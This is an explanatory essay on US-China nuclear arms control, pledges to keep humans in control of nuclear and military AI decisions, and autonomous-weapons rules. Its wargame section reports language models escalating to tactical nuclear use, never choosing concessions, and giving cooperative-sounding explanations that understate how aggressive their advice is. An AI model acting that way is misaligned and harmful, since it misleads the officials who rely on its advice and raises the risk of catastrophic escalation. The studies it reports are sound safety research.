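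Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." China signed a statement with the same words in January 2022, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The statement did not stop China from building more warheads or the United States and Russia from modernising theirs.

The promise of a dialogue is new, because China had resisted joining nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. But the leaders promised only to discuss reducing "risks", which a government can do without giving up any warheads. They did not mention limits, inspections or missile defence. Preventing proliferation mostly concerns other countries, so all three could endorse it while conceding little themselves. According to Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit*, the leaders gave no deadline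 or negotiating format and did not say who would attend.

Trump and Xi also seem to want different things from arms talks. Trump spoke of reducing stockpiles, while Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, an old Chinese position that requires nothing from China until the larger powers disarm. A further difficulty is that Russia wants any new agreement to include Britain and France.

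The next day Trump said that China was building "hot and heavy" and would catch up with the United States within ten years. To match the American stockpile by then, China would have to add about 300 warheads a year, three times the Pentagon's estimate of its peak pace. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, defended the meeting, saying it would be "dangerous" for the three leaders not to talk regularly (Hindustan Times, *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*).

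### Why China refuses limits, and what might come first

The United States has six times as many warheads stockpiled as China and about 50 times as many deployed. A shared ceiling near China's present level would require the United States to give up most of its arsenal, while one near the American level would allow China to build thousands more warheads. Freezing both arsenals at their present size would make China's inferiority permanent, and Beijing says that the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, should make deep cuts first.

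Verification is also riskier for China because its force is smaller. Inspectors who learned where it keeps its mobile missiles would give the Pentagon a list of targets. A treaty that counted only warheads would leave out the missile defences and conventional weapons that worry China most. The fears about AI in the recent Chinese studies may make Beijing even less willing to accept a cap.

The United States is impatient for talks because it has to deter Russia and China together and does not want to accept limits with one while the other's arsenal grows. If China waits to negotiate until the gap between its arsenal and the American one is small, the United States may deploy its stored warheads in the meantime and widen the gap again. Both countries would then pay for a more expensive arms race. They have an economic reason to avoid one, since the new American land-based missile is already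 81 per cent over its original cost estimate, but neither government has let the expense decide its policy.

Several measures would not require China to accept a numerical limit on its arsenal. The easiest is a permanent agreement to notify each other of missile tests. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1988, and China and Russia signed one in 2009. China has already notified the United States of a test once, so an agreement would mainly make a voluntary step mandatory. The US and Chinese militaries could also explain to each other how they check a warning of attack, without revealing where their missiles are. This would be more urgent if China adopts launch on warning.

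Separating nuclear from conventional missiles would be harder. If China kept its nuclear DF-26s in their own units, the United States would be less likely to hit them by accident, but it could also identify them more easily. Western analysts have urged China to do this, but China has not done so.

A bargain over missile defence would address China's main complaint. Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend heavily on which defences and first-strike weapons the United States builds. The United States could, for instance, limit the number of interceptors in orbit while China left some of its silos empty. Both promises would be hard to verify, and the American one would require Trump to accept limits on a project he has personally championed.

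## The 2024 and 2026 pledges on human control

China has never accepted a limit on its warheads, but in November 2024 Xi and Biden promised in Lima, Peru, that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary reported a broader understanding that AI should not take major military action by itself. Both pledges are meant to stop a computer's mistake from starting a war. Neither requires either country to dismantle missiles or admit inspectors, and their value depends largely on what counts as a human decision.

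### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communication links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. AI could be used at five points in this system.

Early-warning software could compare satellite and radar signals with those of known launches and show officers whether they are seeing a missile. Intelligence software could sort photographs and intercepted messages and estimate whether a rival is preparing to attack. Planning software could match weapons to targets and give a leader a short list of options within seconds. Communications software could send orders around damaged links, though an enemy could also use AI to block or forge the orders. Software could also launch the weapons itself.

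Most people fear automatic launch, which has a partial precedent. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders, though by most accounts it left the final order to a small crew in a bunker. Rendall and colleagues think automation might also appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they doubt that every nuclear power would keep a promise not to use it.

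The other uses are more likely because they promise real benefits. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI speeds up decisions and improves warning and targeting, but also creates weaknesses that could lead to accidental escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need repair.

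Officials usually describe the safeguard as a "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, traces the term to a 2012 Pentagon definition. A person is in the loop if the weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack, but the weapon can begin one without permission. These definitions deal with who releases the weapon, so an officer can be in the loop without knowing whether the missiles on the warning screen exist.

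### A false alarm with a human in charge

In a hypothetical crisis, American and Chinese ships are exchanging fire near Taiwan when a Chinese satellite detects several bright flashes over the United States, which are sunlight reflected off high cloud. An AI system combines the flashes with reports of American bombers leaving their bases and a cyberattack on a Chinese radar station, and reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. A second system shows China's leader three ways to retaliate and a clock counting down to when the warheads would land. The leader chooses one of the three, so a human has made the decision, but all of the leader's information about the attack came from machines.

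A high accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose that during a long crisis a real attack would come on one night in 10,000. The warning system never misses an attack, but on one night in 1,000 it mistakes something harmless for an attack. Over 10,000 nights, it would give one true alarm and about ten false ones. It would be right on 99.9 per cent of nights, but each alarm would have only about a one-in-eleven chance of being real.

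A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent. If radar is also wrong on one night in 1,000, both sensors will raise a false alarm together only once in a million nights, and an alarm from both is about 99 per cent likely to be real. But if the same AI model interprets both sets of data, or if engineers trained two models on the same simulated attacks, both may make the same mistake. In the worst case, the chance that the attack is real is still one in eleven, while the officer believes that two sources have confirmed it.

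The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows what a sceptical human can contribute. Satellites reported five incoming American missiles, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Sunlight had in fact triggered the alarm. Petrov's reasons came from outside the warning system. If a future system had already taken into account the political situation and the enemy's likely plans, an officer in his position might have fewer reasons to doubt its warning, especially if it had been right for years.

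People can also misreport what a system correctly shows. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter, and cites the case as an example of people being in the loop only in name. The US Navy's investigators blamed the crew more than the system. They found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but that sailors under stress had reported it descending towards them.

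AI would not necessarily make warning worse. Better software might have recognised the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm, and Rendall and colleagues accept that machines could make some decisions more rational. They also point out that AI improves unevenly, may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and can be misled by an adversary who feeds it false data. The practical danger is that a leader may have only a few minutes to judge whether the system is right, and no way to tell. A government that waits for confirmed explosions before retaliating can survive a false warning. Even if it promises human control, a government that launches on warning, as China may be preparing to do, has much less room for error.

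### A year of bargaining over one sentence

In 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly suggested requiring a human in the loop for the "command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons (Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*). Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that November, a former State Department official told reporters that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to the idea (Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). The two leaders agreed at Woodside to hold talks on AI, but the White House summary did not mention nuclear weapons.

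China's reluctance became public in September 2024, when officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which included human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. China had backed a similar but more general appeal the year before. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman gave no reason for the change, according to Fox News (2024).

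Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested several possible reasons why China did not endorse the blueprint in a newspaper interview excerpted in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese nuclear experts largely supported the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, but Beijing may have feared that accepting it would bring pressure to reveal how its nuclear command works. It may also have been holding back from international rules in protest at American controls on AI chips, or unwilling to support a mostly Western text that Russia opposed. Zhao added that the blueprint contained many other commitments on military AI, so it was unclear whether the nuclear one was the obstacle.

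Sullivan gives a similar account. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that a separate deal with Washington would show a difference between China and Russia. He told an interviewer that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a "trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). He writes in his article that the negotiation took more than a year, but in PBS's *Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) he said it took nearly a year.

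It is unclear what changed between Seoul and Lima. The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Sullivan's reply when reporters asked whether China had changed its position: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He declined to speak for Beijing about its reasons. Nearly everything public about the bargaining comes from him, and he has an interest in presenting a short sentence as a hard-won success.

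China may have found the Lima statement easier to accept than the Seoul blueprint because it did not cover China's sensors, software or communications, and because it came from a bilateral meeting where China could appear as America's equal. No Chinese official has confirmed this. The Seoul blueprint covered "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use, which would include early warning and intelligence, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Sullivan's original proposal was also broader than the wording finally agreed.

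### What each government published after Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both countries' summaries. China's main summary included the nuclear sentence, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but left out the one on military AI. The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both sentences in almost the same words as the American version. Despite the omission, both governments have therefore publicly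 endorsed both pledges.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, but all three accounts place it in a paragraph about AI, which makes its purpose clear. It would also forbid a simple automatic trigger without AI. It does not specify which humans must have control or what they must know, and it leaves each government free to automate everything before the decision.

The United States gave up nothing it had wanted to do. Biden's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human in the loop, and Nover (2024) pointed out in *China says no to AI powered nukes* that a national security memorandum of October 2024 forbade using AI to bypass existing launch procedures. China gave up little that it is known to have wanted, apart from the option of not stating a position. It gained no relief from the US chip export controls, which Xi complained about in Lima and Biden defended.

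### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

The evidence for the second pledge is much weaker. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using "SI" to mean AI. He added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, in a part The Straits Times also reported, he said the agreement was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

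These versions differ in scope. A rule for "any" military decision would apply to a missile battery defending a ship, where a person may have only seconds to react. If the rule covers only "major" operations, a commander might be able to order a campaign and then leave thousands of individual attacks to software. Bessent did not define "major", and his word "involved" is weaker than the Lima word "control", because someone who only starts a programme is still involved in whatever it does afterwards.

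The Chinese account of the same meeting is more general. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reported that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not refer to military operations, and Xinhua presented the words as his own appeal and did not describe an agreement. The appeal resembles China's position in a November 2025 policy paper on arms control, which called for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control.

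The two accounts are compatible, since AI that started a war by itself would not be under human control. But only the American account contains a joint military commitment, and it rests on Bessent's interview. He travelled with Trump, and Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, so he is well placed to know. However, he is a finance minister who was summarising a military understanding on television, and he had reason to list it among the trip's achievements. Trump's reported remark that both leaders want regulation of AI is too vague to settle whether they made that commitment.

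The White House set out the results of the September summit in Washington in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), but the military pledge became public through Bessent's interview instead. According to Udinmwen, neither government had clarified the pledge as of 28 November. The safest description is that Xi endorsed human control of AI in general and, according to Bessent, for major military operations too.

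Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, though in the same interview he argued that American companies had to keep their lead. It is encouraging that the two governments reached the agreement despite Washington's new chip restrictions that week, but a promise that costs neither country any sales is easier to keep separate from a commercial dispute.

### What the other nuclear powers have promised

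The Lima sentence is narrower than what several other governments have accepted. The Arms Control Association lists statements by seven nuclear-armed states, but none by Israel or North Korea.

| State | Recent or main statement | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
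| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| China | Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the same treaty conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays a "decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
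| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI, and endorsement of the Seoul blueprint | Decisions on nuclear use and the actions that inform them |

The American entry is significant because the Trump administration wrote it. In 2024 Sullivan told reporters he had no assurance that the next administration would honour the Lima statement. Trump's officials have at least kept the underlying policy, and their wording is broader than the wording Xi accepted.

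Russia called human control an important constraint in its comments on the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI (79/239). But it opposed writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. The objection suits a government that does not want obligations, but it is partly correct. SIPRI finds that states have not clarified their positions on "human control" or "human-in-the-loop", and that the lack of a shared understanding is holding up progress.

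China and the United States have found it easier to agree on general UN language about AI. Both governments noted in their accounts of the Lima meeting that they had co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI. The resolutions did not require either country to discuss its nuclear command.

### Is a cheap promise worth having?

Critics of the pledge can cite Sullivan, who told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. If no government intended to do so, the pledge has not yet prevented anything.

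No one could check the promise either. Sullivan points out that algorithms, unlike missiles and warheads, cannot be counted, and that it is even harder to work out everything an algorithm can do. Neither government would let an inspector into a command centre, and even if one did, an inspector who examined it on Monday would not know what software its officers installed on Tuesday.

The lack of verification matters less here than it would in a treaty limiting warheads. A leader might gain an advantage by secretly keeping extra missiles, but letting software decide whether to start a nuclear war would mean giving up his most important power. Xi and Trump each have a selfish reason to keep that power, whatever the other does.

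That reason becomes weaker if a government expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war. Automatic retaliation would then look like insurance, as it did to Soviet planners. China is more likely than the United States to be tempted, because it has a smaller arsenal and its military researchers fear that American AI will help find its missiles. A public promise by Xi makes it somewhat harder for a Chinese general to propose such a system. The promise would matter most when Washington would find it hardest to know whether China had kept it.

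Sullivan defends the Lima pledge mainly as a beginning. He called it "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could agree on something about AI, and said at the time that it was a foundation for further work on nuclear risk. Little that happened in the next year and a half supported this view. He told Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but says they did not seem particularly interested. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

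Interest revived in 2026 after American and Chinese officials became alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities. Mythos therefore explains the renewed talks better than the 2024 Lima pledge does, though the pledge may still have influenced their form. Industry sources quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* said that people in the AI business were advising the administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, and cited the nuclear pledge as an example to follow.

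The principle has spread as a norm, but it is not clear that the Lima statement was the cause. The United States, Britain and France had adopted it two years earlier, and India and Russia have not said that the statement persuaded them. The statement's clearest effect was on China, which had declined to endorse the Seoul text in September but accepted a narrower promise in November. Chinese diplomats can no longer treat the whole subject as an American trap without contradicting Xi.

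The obvious next step is to ask China to extend its promise to cover the information behind the decision as well as the decision itself. If Zhao is right about Beijing's fears, China will resist, because discussing how it checks warnings could expose weaknesses in its command system. Each country could start with its own rules, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends because international limits are so hard to verify. For example, it could keep at least one source of warning free of AI and require officers to look at the original satellite and radar data before they see the software's conclusion. Either government could announce such a rule without revealing where its radars are or how well they work. The two countries could compare their rules in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they agreed to in September.

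## Autonomous weapons and military AI

The human-control pledge that Bessent reported from Shenzhen covers "major" military actions, but a war also involves thousands of smaller decisions. The United States and China are both buying machines that could make some of those decisions. If one attacked the wrong boat in the Taiwan Strait during a crisis, the two nuclear powers might respond before they knew what had happened.

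### American drones in large numbers

In a war over Taiwan, US forces would fight thousands of kilometres from home against China, which can build ships and missiles faster. American planners hope that cheap uncrewed weapons will offset these disadvantages. In 2024 Admiral Paparo, the Pacific commander, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion. Recent wars have added a financial motive. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes a "math problem" in the Middle East, where American and allied forces fired expensive interceptors at much cheaper Iranian drones.

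The Replicator initiative of 2023, the Pentagon's first attempt at mass production, aimed to field thousands of expendable drones and has since been absorbed by the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, up from $225.9 million. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the new figure combines buying, training and maintenance for all uncrewed systems in one budget for the first time. The new figure is also only a request. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hegseth was seeking $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority.

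Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to buy drones and adapt them quickly in combat, as Ukraine has done. He announced it on 30 September, along with a study of future warfare (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). One of the study's directors is Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes autonomous weapons and would profit from a larger programme. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the command's start date and said that if Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

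Deliveries so far are more modest than the plans. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to its Middle East command in 2026. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones and about 1,300 were attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). None of these figures covers the Pacific. Not every drone is autonomous, and Fox News notes that getting large groups of drones to coordinate without human help is still difficult, especially when an enemy disrupts their communications.

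In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered work on drone swarms and on AI agents for managing battles, and asked for new commercial models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Armstrong and colleagues modelled this exchange of safety for speed in 2013.

### What China is building, and what outsiders can check

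Chinese military doctrine divides modern warfare into three stages. Mechanised forces relied on tanks and ships, and "informatised" forces on networks and precision weapons. In "intelligentised" warfare, AI helps find targets, plan operations and direct uncrewed forces. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) says that China hopes this will give it an edge over the United States, but that it still faces obstacles at home and abroad.

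China has its own reasons to fear falling behind. Its military researchers worry that American AI will find China's missiles. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, and its military press has complained for years that many commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions under pressure. Software that recommends plans looks like a way to make up for this weakness. China also has an economic advantage because its companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones. Project Ploughshares explains that the government can direct such civilian technology towards military needs under a policy called military-civil fusion.

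Most public evidence about China's military AI comes from parades, purchasing documents and state television. At a September 2025 parade in Beijing, the army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and armed ground robots. The following month Reuters published a study of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It described army tenders for robot dogs and a military vehicle from state-owned Norinco that used a DeepSeek model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. In January 2026 state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones.

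These sources differ in what they can prove. A patent shows that someone had an idea, and a tender shows that the army wants a product. Reuters could not confirm that all the products it found had been built. Television footage shows that a swarm flew, but the army chose the conditions and the best pictures. Outsiders cannot learn from any of this how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a landing craft, or how it performs when an enemy jams its signals. Claims about autonomy are the hardest to check, since satellites cannot show who approves an attack. Project Ploughshares recorded American claims that Chinese manufacturers advertised weapons able to "select and engage targets autonomously", but advertisements are weak evidence of how weapons perform.

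Chinese analysts have a similar problem with American software, though they can read far more about American budgets and plans. Both militaries therefore plan against what the other might have, which favours the more alarming estimates.

### The rules each side accepts

The main American rule is a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive exempts some systems from review, such as a ship's human-supervised automatic defences against a mass of incoming missiles. As of 2023, Project Ploughshares knew of no lethal autonomous weapons in the American inventory,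 but said the United States would probably develop them if its competitors did.

In 2023 the Biden administration launched a voluntary Political Declaration on military AI. Governments that endorse it agree to test their systems, review their legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban anything. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

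Other governments have tried to get both countries to accept the same text at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the general appeal in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed Seoul blueprint in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, since governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones bound by them.

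| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly vote on military AI, 2025 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
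| REAIM document, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The biggest change is in American policy. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons passed in committee in 2023 by 164 to 5. By 2025 the United States was one of only five countries to vote against a resolution that mainly arranged further discussion of military AI. It also opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records both votes. The nuclear vote suggests that the Trump administration dislikes UN rules even where they resemble its own policy. It does not show that the United States wants to automate its missiles, because Britain and France, which have promised human control,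 also voted against the resolution.

China risks little by voting for the resolutions, because they are not binding and American opposition makes a treaty unlikely. American resistance also predates Trump. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 to 3 but did not start treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

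The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to negotiate one. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting the negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva, but the proposal failed, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

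On 21 November, the parties gave government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments, and says that Russian objections over procedure forced organisers to cancel several meetings. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which was only to formulate possible elements of an instrument.

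The conference ended two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The American government was therefore willing to tell China privately that humans should be involved in major military action while refusing a treaty on the same subject. A treaty would bind the United States to every country that joined and could cover many more weapons.

### What China's ban would cover

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a paper for the UN talks that year, it listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, they carry out the whole task without human involvement, nobody can stop them once they start, they attack regardless of the conditions or target, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five to count, so few would qualify.

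A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. China bought one kind, the Harpy, from Israel in the 1990s. The Harpy searches for enemy radars and can attack them without human approval. The swarm in this comparison is a hypothetical group of 200 drones that divide enemy ships among themselves as targets after an operator tells them where to go.

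| China's criterion | Radar-hunting munition | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human involvement in the whole task | No, because people choose the area and the type of target | No, because an operator assigns the mission |
| Impossible to stop | Only if it has no radio link | No, unless jamming cuts the link |
| Attacks regardless of conditions or target | No, it looks for radar signals | No, it looks for ships |
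| Learns beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed | No, unless its software learns in flight |

China's proposed ban would cover neither weapon, although both select and attack targets by themselves once activated. An engineer could exempt almost any weapon by giving it an off switch. The ban would cover only weapons with all five features, which no competent army wants because they might attack its own troops and could not be called back.

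In a 2022 paper, China added that other autonomous weapons were acceptable if humans could suspend them at any time. This condition is stricter than the American directive in one respect, because a weapon that lost its radio link might no longer qualify. But China has not explained how it would apply the condition to jammed drones, which need autonomy most. Its position lets it support a ban without giving up any weapon it is known to be developing.

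### Language models in wargames

Armed forces are also adopting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for analysis and planning. Researchers have tested these models in wargames to learn what advice they might give in a crisis.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the closest test of a US-China crisis, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first chose a response and decided how freely the navy could use a new AI weapon. In the second half, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then played the same game separately, each simulating the discussion within a team.

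The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched the experts on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. The two newer models were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon find targets automatically, but all three models preferred more strongly than the experts did to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the imaginary players hardly disagreed with each other.

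Some expert teams learned that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this made no detectable difference to their recommendations. With 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a human adviser will pay enough attention to a weapon's error rate.

Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer ones play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn both leaders secretly chose from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games both sides used nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. Claude Sonnet 4 went on to use tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini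 chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more violent one.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found more restraint with a simpler method. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight American and Chinese models each resulting question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers that recommended either using or threatening to use them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, so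 a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how often it recommends nuclear options. The models' inconsistency is a bigger concern. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so in about a third of 20-turn games, still well short of 86 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's game. Payne told the models what kind of leader to play, every game produced a winner, and the deadline games had no aftermath, whereas a real president who used a nuclear weapon on the last day of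 an ultimatum would have to deal with the consequences.

The models' choices also match people's less often as a crisis develops. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students' choices about as often in the second round. The models' choices became harsher, as the students' did, but the models' explanations stressed cooperation and stability. An officer who read only the explanation could underestimate how aggressive the advice was.

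Such games can expose faults that an army should know about before it relies on a model, such as unstable answers or changes in behaviour near a deadline. They cannot give the probability that a real crisis will escalate. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that models behave like states. Games involve no real deaths, and a real leader can wait, consult allies or send a private message. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their figures do not show that models are more reckless than officials. Good behaviour in a game does not guarantee good behaviour in a crisis either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method exists for verifying whether a model would make decisions that led to catastrophic escalation. A more useful experiment would give a model's advice to some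 teams of officers but not to others, and compare their decisions.

### Accidents between automated forces

*Technology Roulette*, a 2018 paper by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, makes the best-known argument about accidents. Danzig argued that military superiority does not guarantee security, because the technologies that provide it are new, complex and hard to understand, and rivals deploy them hastily and in secret. He also doubted that keeping a human in the loop would prevent accidents.

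Human operators have already failed to stop an automated weapon system from attacking the wrong target. In March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The operators had seconds to decide, trusted the classification and shot the jet down, killing both crew members. The accident did not start a war because Britain was an ally.

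Two automated forces can also fail when they meet, even if neither malfunctions. Suppose American patrol drones near Taiwan move towards any craft that comes within two kilometres. Chinese drones point their weapons radar at anything that approaches them, American drones jam any weapons radar aimed at them, and Chinese drones treat jamming as the start of an attack and open fire. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and each military could have tested its own drones thoroughly. But once an American and a Chinese drone come within two kilometres of each other, the rules lead to shooting within seconds. Neither side could have found the problem in advance, because they can't test their software against each other's.

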